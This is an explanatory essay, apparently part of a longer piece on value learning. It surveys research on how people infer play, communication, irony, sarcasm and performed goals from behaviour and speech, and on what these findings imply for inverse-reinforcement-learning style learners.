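Some actions, such as dancing, have no goal outside the movement itself. In *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) showed adults a cartoon character who jumps, slides left and comes back, jumps, slides right and comes back, then jumps and slides left again. For 26 viewers, there were colored balls above him and a box on each side, so he seemed to be sorting the balls by color. All 26 said he intended to sort them. Another 102 viewers saw the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 50 said he intended the movements themselves, either to jump and slide or to move in a pattern, while a third still named an outside goal, such as trying to see over something.

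The explanation people chose also changed what they expected next. The one ball left over belonged in the left-hand box, but continuing the pattern meant moving right. Almost everyone who saw the balls expected Tim to go left. Of those who saw empty space and took the movement to be the goal, 84 percent expected the pattern to continue. Those who saw empty space but imagined a goal beyond the movement itself were split roughly evenly. In a second experiment, 14 of 30 viewers took the movements to be Tim's goal when he moved by himself, but none of 30 did when a machine pushed him while he slept.

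Schachner and Carey use probability theory to explain why people don't always conclude "she just wanted to move like that," even though it can explain any movement. Suppose a computer prints either random even numbers up to 100 or random powers of two up to 100, and it prints 16 and 64. Both rules allow this, but there are fifty such even numbers and only seven powers of two (counting 1), so the evidence favors powers of two by about 51 to 1. Similarly, the idea that someone is moving for the sake of moving allows so many different movements that it only weakly predicts any particular one, and a specific outside goal is a better explanation whenever one fits.

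Armstrong and Mindermann's examples of useless explanations include a similar catch-all, that a person wants to do whatever she does. People seem to use such explanations only as a last resort. They can do this because they expect some goals to be more common than others, and a learner would need similar expectations to do the same.

Answers to Schachner and Carey's open-ended question also give a rough idea of how readily people think of play unprompted. Only 9 of the 102 people who saw the empty space said that Tim was entertaining himself or somebody else, and 7 said that he was dancing. The children in Chu and Schulz's first experiment had a much easier task because they knew in advance that one of the two characters was playing.

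### Movements that look like messages

A strange movement may also be a message. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, had 30 adults watch 23 videos of a dot, which stood for an anthropologist walking around an island. The viewers read that in about half the videos she was trying to communicate with a helicopter overhead, and that otherwise she was getting on with tasks. They rated each path from 1 (definitely not communicating) to 7 (definitely communicating). The researchers measured how unlikely each path was for someone with a practical goal, which they call its rarity:

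rarity = 1 − (shortest distance from start to end / distance walked)

Someone who walks 100 meters and ends up 50 meters from where she started scores 0.5, and someone who ends up back where she started scores 1. The correlation between rarity and the average rating was 0.80, and 0.87 in a repeat of the study with new viewers. Retracing the same path several times made the movement look even more like a message.

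Then they put lakes close along both sides of some of the paths, leaving the anthropologist almost no other route. The average rating for those paths fell from 4.64 to 2.99, and a repeat gave a similar drop. So viewers were comparing each path with the routes the ground allowed, not just reacting to odd shapes. A learner whose map leaves out the lakes would see messages in paths that the lakes had forced. Freedman and colleagues found a similar problem when a robot is wrong about a person's options.

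Distance is a crude measure, though, because plenty of inefficient behavior still has a practical goal. Someone who zigzags toward a tree is probably going to the tree. Royka and colleagues therefore also built a model that adds up how well every practical goal explains the movement:

P(W|a) ∝ P(W) × Σ P(a|g) P(g|W)

Here a is the movement, W is the hypothesis that the person has some practical goal, and g is one such goal, for example reaching a particular spot. P(a|g) is the probability of that movement from someone with goal g, and P(g|W) is how likely the goal was beforehand, which the model sets equal for all goals. The sum runs over every g. When no goal makes the movement likely, the total is small and the model infers that the person probably isn't pursuing a practical goal. A value learner that already computes P(a|g) for each goal on its list could do the same sum with little extra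 computation, and a low total would be a sign that the true explanation may not be on the list.

The model's output correlated with people's ratings at 0.77, slightly less than the simple distance measure did. It underrated back-and-forth paths and overrated wandering paths that drift in one direction. Royka and colleagues think this is because people care how soon it becomes clear that a movement has no practical goal, whereas the model's final score doesn't depend on timing. Without those two kinds of path, the correlation rises to 0.90, but leaving out the worst-fitting cases usually improves a fit.

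The researchers also tested whether viewers called a path a message only because they couldn't think of another explanation. They asked other people to invent practical explanations for the same paths and rate how hard this was. Rarer paths were not reliably harder to explain. The correlation between rarity and difficulty was 0.10 the first time and 0.38 the second, so some of the effect may still come from viewers running out of ideas.

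The pattern also held for real hands. In another set of videos, a woman stirring a bowl stops to do something ordinary, such as wiping her hands or moving her hair. In altered versions, she makes the same movement in the wrong place, where it could achieve nothing, and repeats it three times. Viewers had to say whether somebody else was in the room. For the altered movements, Americans said yes 95 percent of the time, and the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon, said yes 79 percent of the time. For the ordinary movements, both groups mostly said she was alone. When viewers were asked instead to pick the communicative movement from a pair, the Tsimane' chose the misplaced one only 56 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for Americans. This could mean the Tsimane' have a weaker intuition or just less practice with odd tests. Viewers in the helicopter study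 and the study that asked about somebody else in the room also knew that about half the videos showed what they were looking for.

Royka and colleagues point out that a practical explanation can also hide a message, as when someone scratches an eye with their middle finger. They found that people interpret a movement as communication when an observer is present, but fall back on Schachner and Carey's explanation that the movement is its own goal when nobody is around.

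### Play, ritual, habit or mistake?

An observer who sees someone act inefficiently can infer that the obvious explanation is wrong, but not which other explanation is right. A man who walks three times around an empty chair may be playing, performing a ritual, looking for a dropped contact lens or avoiding a wet patch on the floor.

Other people's behavior can help show that someone is playing or pretending. Bas and Mascaro (2023), in *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, showed cartoons to 32 infants aged 15 months. One character took the shortest route to a target, and another took a long route although a short one was open. A third character either watched them both or followed each of them along its route. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. When the third character had only watched, they looked longer if it later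 approached the inefficient character (17 seconds against 10), as though they expected it to prefer the efficient one. When it had copied both routes, they looked longer if it approached the efficient character (21 seconds against 14). Two people who take the same pointless detour probably have some connection, whereas strangers might take the same shortcut independently. So a learner that sees two friends hop around the same lamppost every morning can infer much more about their friendship than about lampposts.

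People also consider what is normal for a particular person. Jara-Ettinger's *Beyond rationality* summarizes experiments in which people quickly learned someone's habitual extra movements and discounted them when working out that person's goal. For example, if someone always bounces as he walks, his bouncing doesn't show that he is playing. Learning such habits requires watching the same person for a while, which a learner trained on short clips of many strangers cannot do.

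More often, the person who is pretending helps others recognize it. In 2004 Angeline Lillard and David Witherington reported that mothers change how they act when they pretend to eat in front of their toddlers. In that study and later ones, pretending mothers moved faster, made sound effects, varied their pitch more and exaggerated their smiles. They caught the child's eye, did the pretend action and then smiled. Japanese mothers do much the same. A record of hand position without the face or voice loses nearly all of these cues.

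Parents also mark the difference between pretending and joking. Hoicka and Butcher (2015), in *Parents Produce Explicit Cues which Help Toddlers Distinguish Joking and Pretending*, observed parents with children aged 16 to 24 months, 25 pairs playing with actions and 40 playing with words. The parents showed more disbelief in what they were doing when they joked than when they pretended. Toddlers seem to notice the difference. Hoicka and Martin (2016), in *Two-Year-Olds Distinguish Pretending and Joking*, tested 72 two-year-olds and found that they protested more against jokes than against pretending. This makes sense because pretending that a shoe is a telephone follows a rule the child can join in with, while putting the shoe on one's head as a joke breaks a rule.

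Children recognize some playful intentions before they can talk much. Teasing combines a mildly provocative act with friendly signals, as when someone holds out a toy, then pulls it back and smiles. Colle, Grosse and colleagues found in *Just teasing* (2023) that by 12 months infants react differently to an adult who teases them than to one who is trying to do something or refusing to. Telling a joke from a mistake seems to come later. Elena Hoicka and Merideth Gattis had a researcher do things wrong in front of toddlers, sometimes laughing and sometimes saying "oops!". According to the summary in *Little comedians* (2008), children from 25 months up tended to copy the wrong action when she laughed and to correct it when she said "oops!". The action was equally wrong in both cases, so the children were responding to the laugh or the "oops!".

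Pretend emotions are harder to recognize. Serrat, Amadó and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Emotional Expressions*, showed 79 children silent videos of other children playing and asked them whether the emotions were real. In some videos, a girl playing the baby pretends to be sad after her "mother" scolds her. In others, a child pretends to be angry with a doll for knocking over a tower. Children aged six to eight were nearly always right. Those aged three to five did well on sadness but no better than guessing on anger.

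The children's accuracy varied with the reasons they gave. Children who mentioned that the characters were playing were right 98 percent of the time, and those who mentioned the character's expression or emotion were right 89 percent of the time. Those who pointed to events in the story, such as the doll knocking down the tower, were right only 63 percent of the time. They had taken the story at face value, and the anger makes sense within the story. The 98 percent is less impressive because "she's only playing" nearly restates the answer. The analysis also left out the videos of real emotions, so a child who said "pretending" every time would have got a perfect score.

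Even parents, who know their child and can see and hear everything, are sometimes unsure whether the child is joking. *Playing with Expectations* (Airenti, 2016) collects parents' accounts of their children's jokes. In many of them, the child deliberately gets something wrong soon after learning to get it right. One girl of two and a half, asked what a horse says, answered "moo" and laughed. Airenti argues that the child's enjoyment comes from the parent's uncertainty about whether this is a joke or a mistake. Another girl of the same age, Becky, told her mother that a cat says "chirp", laughed, and then explained that it really meows. Her explanation showed that she was joking, but most children don't explain, so the parent has only a cheeky smile to judge by.

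## How do listeners work out that a speaker means something else, and how often do they fail?

Becky explained her joke by telling her mother that cats really meow, but adults rarely explain their irony, because an explanation spoils the joke. Suppose a woman looks out at a blizzard and says "lovely weather" with a straight face to the man beside her. He has to work out that she doesn't think so. Philosophers and linguists have proposed three main accounts of how he does it. They disagree about what he has to notice and about what the remark reveals about her, which is what a value learner needs to know.

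### Three accounts of irony

The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation expect each other to follow maxims, such as not saying what they believe to be false. If a speaker breaks this maxim so openly that she clearly isn't trying to deceive the listener, he assumes that she still wants to tell him something and settles on the opposite of what she said. In the blizzard, he has to notice that "lovely weather" is false and that she expects him to notice.

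Grice's account fits this remark but not every ironic one. She could have said "it's a bit fresh out", which is an understatement but true. Oprea and Magdy (2020) point out in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* that sarcastic understatements can be true, and that metaphors can be openly false without being sarcastic. Grice's account also doesn't make clear why anyone would say the opposite of the truth, as Kao and Goodman (2015) note in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*.

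Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson thought that Grice had mistaken the purpose of irony. The listener can tell that "lovely weather" is ironic only if he already knows what the speaker thinks of the weather, so the speaker can't be saying it to inform him of that. In their view, she is echoing a thought to show her attitude toward it. The thought might be the forecast, her own hope at breakfast, or the general idea that a holiday should have nice weather. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, describes the speaker as dissociating herself, without saying so, from a thought that she attributes to someone. The listener has to notice both that she is echoing a thought and that she is scornful of it.

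People also echo each other without irony, so the account relies heavily on scorn to tell ironic echoes from other echoes. Roger Kreuz and Sam Glucksberg tried to narrow the account by requiring that the echo remind the listener of a failed expectation or a broken norm. Other critics complained that it is often hard to say whose thought the speaker is echoing. Sperber and Wilson replied to this complaint in *Irony and relevance* (1998) and maintained that irony is always an echo. But if the source can be a vague hope that nobody has voiced, almost any remark has something to echo, and the theory becomes hard to test.

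Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig proposed that the speaker is pretending. She plays a foolish person who would call a blizzard lovely, talking to an imaginary listener who would believe it. The real listener has to recognize that she is pretending and that she is mocking the character she plays. This makes irony closely related to the pretend play in the last section, though the pretense lasts for one sentence. The account has a similar weakness to the echo account, because parody is also pretense and needn't be ironic. In one version, the speaker and listener pretend together, but then the listener would have to recognize the irony before joining in. Some writers, including Popa-Wyatt (2014), combine echo and pretense.

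Evidence about how people interpret real ironic remarks is inconclusive. For *Interpreting Verbal Irony* (2019), Ghosh, Musi and colleagues collected 1,000 ironic tweets and had five people rewrite each one to say what the writer meant. In a sample of 500 rewrites, about 42 percent replaced a word with its opposite, such as "love" with "hate", and 28 percent added a "not". These results seem to favor Grice, but the instructions included a dictionary definition of irony that mentions "especially the opposite of the literal meaning", so the researchers had more or less asked for opposites. About 3 percent of the rewrites took the form "I wish you hadn't", which fits the echo account better because it expresses a disappointed hope. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the theories complement each other.

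The rewrites also show that recognizing irony doesn't tell a listener exactly what the speaker thinks. One tweet called pictures of someone holding dead animals "so flattering". One reader took this to mean the pictures were not flattering, and another that they were gross. A learner that correctly reverses the remark would still have to guess how strongly the speaker felt.

When it applies, Sperber and Wilson's echo account is the most useful of the three for a value learner, because it lets the listener infer that the speaker had expected or wanted better weather, and perhaps that she had been planning a walk. On Grice's account, he learns only that she thinks the weather is bad, which he could have guessed by looking outside.

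### The basic Rational Speech Act model

None of these accounts gives a procedure that a machine could follow. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, does. It is a probabilistic model in which a listener reasons about why a speaker chose these words, and it has three steps:

literal listener: L₀(m|u) ∝ P(m) if u is literally true of m, and 0 otherwise

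speaker: S(u|m) ∝ L₀(m|u)^α

pragmatic listener: L₁(m|u) ∝ S(u|m) × P(m)

u is what the speaker says, m is a meaning she might want to convey, and P(m) is how likely that meaning was before she spoke. The literal listener rules out every meaning that would make the words false. The speaker prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right meaning, and α measures how strongly she prefers them. The pragmatic listener works backward from her words to her meaning. The full model also allows for some phrases being more common than others. The speaker is very similar to the Boltzmann-rational person of the first section, with being understood as her reward, and the pragmatic listener corresponds to the IRL method.

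The model was built for remarks like "I ate some of the biscuits", from which a listener normally infers that the speaker left a few. Suppose she is equally likely to have eaten all of them or only some, and that α is 1. "Some" is literally true in both cases, so a literal listener who hears it gives each a 50 percent chance. If she ate them all, "some" would give the literal listener 50 percent confidence in the truth and "all" would give him 100 percent, so she says "all" twice as often as "some". If she ate only some, she has to say "some". The pragmatic listener reasons that she would say "some" with probability 1 if she ate only some and 1/3 if she ate them all, and concludes with 75 percent confidence that there are biscuits left.

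*(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) uses the remark "The weather is amazing", made during a blizzard, to show where the model fails. Suppose the speaker thinks the weather is terrible, OK or amazing, and uses one of those three words to describe it. Because of the snow, the listener starts with a probability of 89 percent for terrible, 10 percent for OK and 1 percent for amazing (these numbers are invented for illustration).

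The word "amazing" is literally true only of amazing weather, so the literal listener becomes certain that the speaker finds the weather amazing. A speaker who finds the weather terrible would therefore never call it amazing. The pragmatic listener starts out 89 percent sure that she finds it terrible, but he multiplies that by zero and also becomes certain that she finds it amazing, even though snow is piling up outside.

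Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues prove that this listener can never infer a meaning that would make the words literally false. The first step gives such a meaning a probability of zero, and the later steps only multiply that zero or raise it to a positive power, so it stays zero. Assuming a cleverer speaker or looking more carefully at the weather doesn't help. In the biscuit example, he only had to choose between two meanings that the words allowed. Unlike the learner that watched the mother's chess game, this listener considers the right explanation, but his model of speakers rules it out.

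### Adding the speaker's feelings

Kao and Goodman repaired the model by allowing the speaker to talk about something other than the weather itself. She may instead want to convey whether she feels good or bad about it, or how strongly she feels. The listener doesn't know which of the three topics she has in mind, so he considers them all. The speaker chooses words that would give a literal listener the right idea about her topic, even if they give him the wrong idea about the others. If her topic is how strongly she feels, "amazing" works as well as "terrible", because people have strong feelings about both kinds of weather.

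The blizzard now comes out differently. Kao and Goodman's model matched people best when it gave a probability of 0.3 to the weather as the topic, 0.3 to good or bad feelings and 0.4 to strength of feeling. As a simplification, suppose that terrible and amazing weather always cause strong feelings and that OK weather never does. A speaker who finds the weather terrible says "terrible" when her topic is one of the first two. When it is the strength of her feelings, she picks either strong word half the time. So she says "amazing" with a probability of 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. By the same reasoning, a speaker who really finds the weather amazing says so with a probability of 0.8. The pragmatic listener combines these with what he sees outside:

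terrible: 0.89 × 0.2 = 0.178

OK: 0.10 × 0 = 0

amazing: 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008

He is now about 96 percent sure that she thinks the weather is terrible. If she says "OK" instead, he still takes her to mean OK, so he is using her words as well as the snow he sees. A friend on the phone who can't see the weather, and who thinks terrible and amazing weather equally likely, would be 80 percent sure she meant "amazing" literally.

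In Kao and Goodman's simulations, a listener could recognize irony only if it considered how strong the speaker's feelings were, as well as whether they were good or bad. A listener that considered only good and bad feelings could recognize exaggeration, such as "terrible" for weather that was merely bad. But it took "The weather is terrible" literally on a glorious day, because a speaker with only good or bad feelings to convey would have had no reason to say it.

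They tested the model with nine pictures of weather, from sunshine to snow. First, 49 people rated how someone looking at each picture would judge the weather and feel about it, which gave the model its starting probabilities. Then 59 people read what a speaker had said to a friend while both looked at the scene, and judged what she really thought and felt. The table gives the correlation between these judgments and the predictions of several versions of the model.

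| Version of the model | Weather | Good or bad feelings | Strength of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Ignores the words and uses only the picture | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Considers good and bad feelings | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Also considers strength of feeling | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The full model comes close to the best score that the noise in people's answers allows. The second row shows that a listener who ignored the speaker and looked only at the weather would also do well. The speaker's words mainly help the listener infer her feelings. They also help identify irony. People rated a remark as more ironic the further the model's estimate of the speaker's feelings was from what her words suggested (a correlation of 0.86).

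These participants recognized the irony because they knew that most people dislike blizzards. A value learner has a different problem, because it has to find out what this particular person likes. If she is a skier, she may mean "amazing" literally, and a learner that starts from what most people think will interpret her delight as sarcasm. In the example above, the listener infers irony whenever he initially considers "terrible" more than four times as likely as "amazing". Sperber and Wilson's objection to Grice applies here in another form, since the listener needs to know the speaker's opinion before he can tell what her remark implies about it.

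Hearing more remarks would help with the skier, but it could mislead the learner about someone else. Each time a person calls a blizzard amazing, the odds that she likes blizzards are multiplied by 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2). If the learner assumes that her opinion is stable and that the remarks are independent, after the fourth one it will be about 74 percent confident that she likes blizzards. This is right for the skier, but a man who hates snow and makes the same dry joke every winter morning will lead the learner to the same conclusion just as quickly. In the model, people who hate blizzards say "amazing" one time in five, but he says it every time.

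Kao and Goodman acknowledge that their model leaves out the ideas behind both the echo and pretense accounts. It represents neither a forecast that turned out wrong nor a character the speaker is playing.

### Adding a hidden rhetorical strategy

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues object that a modeler would have to work out the relevant feelings again for every situation. A teacher who says "this one is really sharp" about a pupil who failed her entrance test may be frustrated, trying to be funny, or checking whether the principal is listening. They think a listener can understand the teacher without knowing which. So they model the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as literal speech, irony, exaggeration or understatement, instead of the speaker's reasons.

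Each strategy r has its own rule for which words can express which meanings. The rule for literal speech is the old one. Under the rule for irony, "amazing" can express "terrible" and can't express "amazing". The listener goes through the three RSA steps once for each strategy and then averages the results, giving more weight to the strategies that seem likelier in context c:

L₁(m|c,u) = Σ L₁(m|c,u,r) × P(r|c,u)

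The sum runs over every r. In the blizzard, the listener concludes that the speaker finds the weather amazing if he takes her remark literally, and terrible if he takes it as ironic. In this simple case, if he thinks there is a 90 percent chance that she is being ironic, he ends up 90 percent sure that she finds the weather terrible. He can use the model to work out what the remark would mean if it were ironic, but he has to get the probability of irony from somewhere else.

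The researchers compared both models with human judgments by averaging the gap between the probability that a model gave each meaning and the probability that people gave it. For the weather remarks, the average gap was 12.3 percentage points for the model with rhetorical strategies and 12.8 for the model with feelings. For remarks about prices, such as "The electric kettle costs 1001 dollars", the gaps were 4.7 and 4.4 points respectively.

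The weather result is less impressive than it looks, because people had already done the hardest part and the model still only tied. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues took the probability of irony from people's ratings of how ironic each remark was, and trained a small neural network on some of the human interpretations to learn the rules for each strategy. For prices, they wrote the rules by hand and gave each of four strategies the same probability. They attribute the slightly worse score to these equal probabilities, which led the model to treat a remark that a kettle cost 51 dollars as a possible understatement. When they used a small language model to estimate the probability of irony instead, it treated too many sincere remarks as likely to be ironic.

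A value learner might want both repairs, because the list of strategies is easier to reuse across situations and the feelings are closer to what the learner is trying to find out. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues prove that their equations can reproduce any model of Kao and Goodman's type, so a designer wouldn't have to choose. Either way, the learner needs a good estimate of how often people are ironic in a given setting.

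### How often do people get it wrong?

People who are being ironic tend to overestimate how clear they are. In experiments that Justin Kruger and colleagues published in 2005, e-mail senders expected recipients to read the tone of 97 percent of their messages correctly, but recipients read 84 percent correctly. The senders probably found it hard to imagine reading the words without already knowing the intended tone.

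Writers try to make up for the lack of tone of voice with emoji, capitals, stretched spellings and rows of exclamation marks. Kumar and Jaidka (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested how much these cues help. They took posts from Vent, a social network where people tag each post with the emotion they are feeling, and asked 513 readers to identify the emotion. Each reader saw 32 posts, half of them sarcastic and half with the cues removed. When the cues were present, readers got 1.3 more right out of eight for sincere posts and 0.9 more for sarcastic posts, though the gain for sarcastic posts was less clear in a second analysis that allowed for other differences. Overall, sarcasm cut the odds of a correct answer by about 70 percent and nearly tripled the odds that a reader would answer "uncertain".

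A language model sorted the posts into sarcastic and sincere, and two researchers then checked each label against the post and its emotion tag. Nobody asked the writers whether they meant their posts sarcastically, so the result applies to posts that outsiders regard as sarcastic and may miss the driest ones.

Kumar and Jaidka also held group discussions with 25 people, which suggest why the cues are unreliable. In one post, someone whose record player had apparently just arrived thanked FedEx in capitals with a row of heart-eyed emoji. One participant thought the extra emoji showed strong feeling, but another said they would use that many mostly when being sarcastic. When participants were unsure, they tended to choose the more negative interpretation.

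People's existing beliefs also affect whether they think a speaker is serious. On the American television show *The Colbert Report*, the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit and almost never stepped out of character. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) showed 332 students a three-minute clip in which Colbert argued with Amy Goodman, a liberal radio host, about reporters who travel with the army. The more conservative the students were, the more they agreed that Colbert only pretended to be joking and meant what he said about liberals. Liberal students were more likely to say that he was being satirical. The two groups did not differ reliably in how funny they found him.

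The effect was modest. After LaMarre and colleagues controlled for sex, party, viewing habits and a few other things, political ideology explained about 6 percent of the differences in how serious the students thought he was. Their sample came from communication courses at one university, and only 14 percent called themselves Republicans. Still, people could laugh equally at the same clip while disagreeing about who the joke was on, so a learner that took shared laughter as a sign that everyone understood the frame would be wrong. LaMarre and colleagues cite a similar finding from 1974 about *All in the Family*, a comedy whose main character was a parody of a bigot. Viewers who shared his politics thought he was making legitimate points.

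Poe's law is the internet adage that without a winking smiley or some other clear sign of humor, somebody will mistake any parody of an extreme view for the real thing. It comes from a comment that Nathan Poe left on a Christian forum in 2005. People also use the term when someone mistakes a sincere extremist for a parodist. The adage is more a joke than a law, and it isn't evidence of how often either mistake happens.

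### Author labels and reader labels

To count the mistakes, researchers need to know what the writer meant. An author label is the writer's own report of whether something was meant as a joke, and a reader label is a reader's judgment of the same thing. Reader labels are much easier to collect, because researchers can pay strangers to label old posts. A value learner usually needs author labels, since it is meant to infer what the author thinks. Reader labels are more useful for predicting how an audience will react to a post.

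In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) measured how far the two differ. They asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones they had posted, and had them explain the sarcastic one and rewrite it sincerely. Three readers labeled each of the 459 tweets in a test set, and the majority label became the tweet's label. The readers came from similar backgrounds, to limit disagreement about what counts as sarcasm.

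The readers recognized 61 of the 87 tweets that their writers had meant sarcastically and missed the other 26, or 30 percent. They also called 50 sincere tweets sarcastic, so 45 percent of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere. They agreed with the writers on 83 percent of all the tweets, only slightly more than the 81 percent that someone would have scored by answering "sincere" every time.

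A stranger probably could not have recognized the irony in some of the missed tweets. One contributor had gone to a book signing, where the writer accused them of lying about having to catch a flight to Singapore. Afterward the contributor thanked the writer on Twitter for being so entertaining. Nothing in the tweet contradicts the sincere interpretation, so the listener in Grice's account would have no falsehood to notice. A friend who had heard the story would understand the tweet immediately.

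False alarms could be a bigger problem outside the study, where sarcasm may be rarer than in Oprea and Magdy's data, in which one tweet in five was sarcastic. Suppose that only one tweet in fifty is sarcastic, and that readers still recognize 70 percent of the sarcastic tweets and suspect 13 percent of the sincere ones. About nine in ten of the tweets they call sarcastic would be sincere. Real readers might become less suspicious if they met less sarcasm. But a learner with a fixed detector would not, and if it reversed the meaning of every tweet it flagged, it would introduce more errors than it corrected.

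Oprea and Magdy (2020) tested whether readers recognize sarcasm better when the writer is like them. They used tweets by British women and American men, all aged 25 to 34. When British women of the same age called one of the British women's tweets sarcastic, they were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for American men over 45. Both groups recognized about the same share of the sarcastic tweets (63 and 62 percent), so the older men differed mainly in calling more non-sarcastic tweets sarcastic. With the American men's tweets, readers of the same background had a smaller advantage, and some other groups did slightly better than they did. Each set included only 30 sarcastic tweets, which is too few to say much about any particular group.

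The researchers then let the readers open each tweet on Twitter and look at the author's profile and other posts. The young British women now recognized 72 percent of the sarcasm in their peers' tweets, up from 63, but only 58 percent of the tweets they called sarcastic were actually sarcastic, down from 65. The extra context seems to have made them suspect sarcasm more often without making them more accurate. It did help non-native English speakers catch up with native speakers. This doesn't show that context is useless, though, because a stranger's profile is a poor substitute for knowing the person.

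Even readers who follow the same instructions can differ a lot in how readily they suspect sarcasm. For *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a collection of 436 texts in an African language, one reader labeled 31 percent of the texts sarcastic, another 41 percent and a third 46 percent. A discussion afterward showed that all three recognized the same signs of sarcasm but differed in how much evidence they wanted. A majority vote hides this disagreement and doesn't show which reader was closest to what the writers meant. A program trained on such votes will learn to predict how readers label a text rather than what its writer meant. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) cites earlier work in which the scores of such programs fell by more than half when researchers tested them against labels from the writers themselves.

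People sometimes add "#sarcasm" to their own tweets, but these hashtags are a flawed source of author labels. Some people who use the tag are talking about sarcasm rather than being sarcastic, and a writer is most likely to add it when the sarcasm would be hard to recognize otherwise. Oprea and Magdy re-examined an older collection in which readers had labeled tweets with the tags removed, and found that the readers had taken 58 percent of the originally tagged tweets as sincere. None of the sarcastic tweets in *iSarcasm* had such a tag, so a learner that relied on tags would have missed them all.

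Author labels have weaknesses too. The contributors to *iSarcasm* chose which tweets to submit, were paid for them, and may have picked ones that were easy to explain. They submitted 1,236 tweets as sarcastic, and 777 passed the checks, which included a linguist's judgment of whether each explanation made sense. Some authors may also not know whether they meant what they said. If somebody asked the nurse a year later whether she had meant it when she told her sister she was quitting tomorrow, she might honestly say she had never decided.

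## What happens when people act for an audience, or for the learner itself?

A woman who calls a blizzard lovely wants her listener to know she doesn't mean it. But a teenager who orders black coffee in front of his friends wants them to think of him as someone who drinks black coffee. If he performs well, the order looks ordinary, so a learner can't rely on the clues that reveal play and irony, such as wasted effort or an obviously false remark.

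### Inverse inverse planning

Cognitive scientists call inferring goals from actions inverse planning, because it runs planning backward. IRL infers reward functions in the same way. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) models actors and storytellers as choosing a character's actions so that the audience will infer the goals they intend. The model assumes that the audience uses Bayes' rule and treats the character as Boltzmann-rational.

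Their first example is a baby who may want either candy or a cupcake. If the baby crawls south, it probably wants the candy, but it might want the cupcake. An actor playing a baby that wants the cupcake might go west instead, which is a worse route but makes the goal clearer.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works. A baby who wants the candy goes south 90 percent of the time and west 2 percent, while a baby who wants the cupcake goes south 60 percent of the time and west 20 percent. An audience that starts out thinking the two goals equally likely will be 40 percent sure of the cupcake after a step south, but 91 percent sure after a step west. The actor therefore goes west, although a real baby who wanted the cupcake would go south three times as often as west.

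Chandra and colleagues wrote a program that makes such choices for short cartoons. A robot and a living cube of cheese move around a kitchen with one pink tile and one green tile. Each character may want to reach a tile. The robot can push the cheese, and it may also want to help or hinder it. In one cartoon, the program at first only planned the best moves for a helpful robot. The cheese reached the pink tile by itself and the robot settled on the green one, so the robot looked indifferent. The program then searched for the moves that would best convince a simulated viewer that the robot was helping, and the robot pushed the cheese to the pink tile and stepped back. To show hindering, the robot blocked the cheese's way to the green tile but never stood on it, because then it might have seemed to want the tile for itself.

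The researchers asked 98 people whether the robot in each cartoon was helping, hindering or indifferent. When the robot was meant to be helping, 73 percent of viewers recognized this in the cartoons planned for an audience, compared with 6 percent in the others. For hindering, the figures were 62 and 29 percent. Indifference showed no reliable difference, because two characters who ignore each other already look indifferent. According to the paper's introduction, viewers in one study were nine times more likely to recognize the relationship correctly, but the advantage ranged from about twelvefold for helping to none for indifference.

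A second experiment used videos of a simulated hopping lamp dragging a box up a hill. In some, the program made the lamp struggle with a light box as if it were heavy. Thirty-five people who didn't know the lamp might be pretending compared pairs of the videos. About 96 percent thought the pretending lamp's box was heavier than another box of the same weight, and about 69 percent thought it was heavier than a box that weighed five times as much.

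A standard IRL learner is in the same position as these viewers. It makes the inference that the performer is trying to steer, so it recovers the character's goals rather than the actor's. If it observes an actor playing a miser, it will infer that she loves money, with higher confidence the better she acts. It will also infer that the teenager likes black coffee, which is what he wants his friends to believe.

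Royka and colleagues' model looks for behavior that no goal explains. That wouldn't help much here, because a good performance gives the audience a goal that explains everything it sees. Chandra and colleagues similarly wanted their characters to look rational, so their program favors actions that a viewer would judge to be rational.

A learner could do better by estimating what the teenager's friends would infer from his order and whether he would want them to infer it. That would require information about who was watching and what he thought they believed about him, which a record of café orders doesn't contain.

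### Showing and doing

Acting for an observer can also help the observer. Someone who is cooking a chicken for dinner washes her hands after touching the raw meat. If she is teaching a beginner, she also makes sure that he sees her do it. Ho, Littman and colleagues studied this difference in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). They modeled a teacher who expects the observer to use ordinary IRL and chooses a path accordingly:

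P_showing(j|R) ∝ P_observing(R|j)^α

Here j is the path the teacher takes and R is the true reward function. P_observing(R|j) is how strongly the observer will believe in R after seeing the path, and α is how much the teacher favors informative paths. This is the speaker's rule from the RSA model, with paths in place of words. It also explains how people choose examples. A teacher who wants to explain "even numbers" does better with 2, 18 and 202 than with 2, 2 and 2, although all of these numbers are even.

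In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, and others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, one way of approaching made it clearer early on where the person was heading. People showing a partner chose it an average of 1.8 times out of three, compared with about once for people who only had to reach the goal. They did this even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway.

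In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of colored tiles. Each of three colors was either safe or lost them two points when they stepped on it. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it to someone else crossed more of the safe colors and revisited tiles more often, 1.38 times on average against 0.10. This looks rather like the child in Chu and Schulz's study who went around the spiral five times, but it had a practical purpose.

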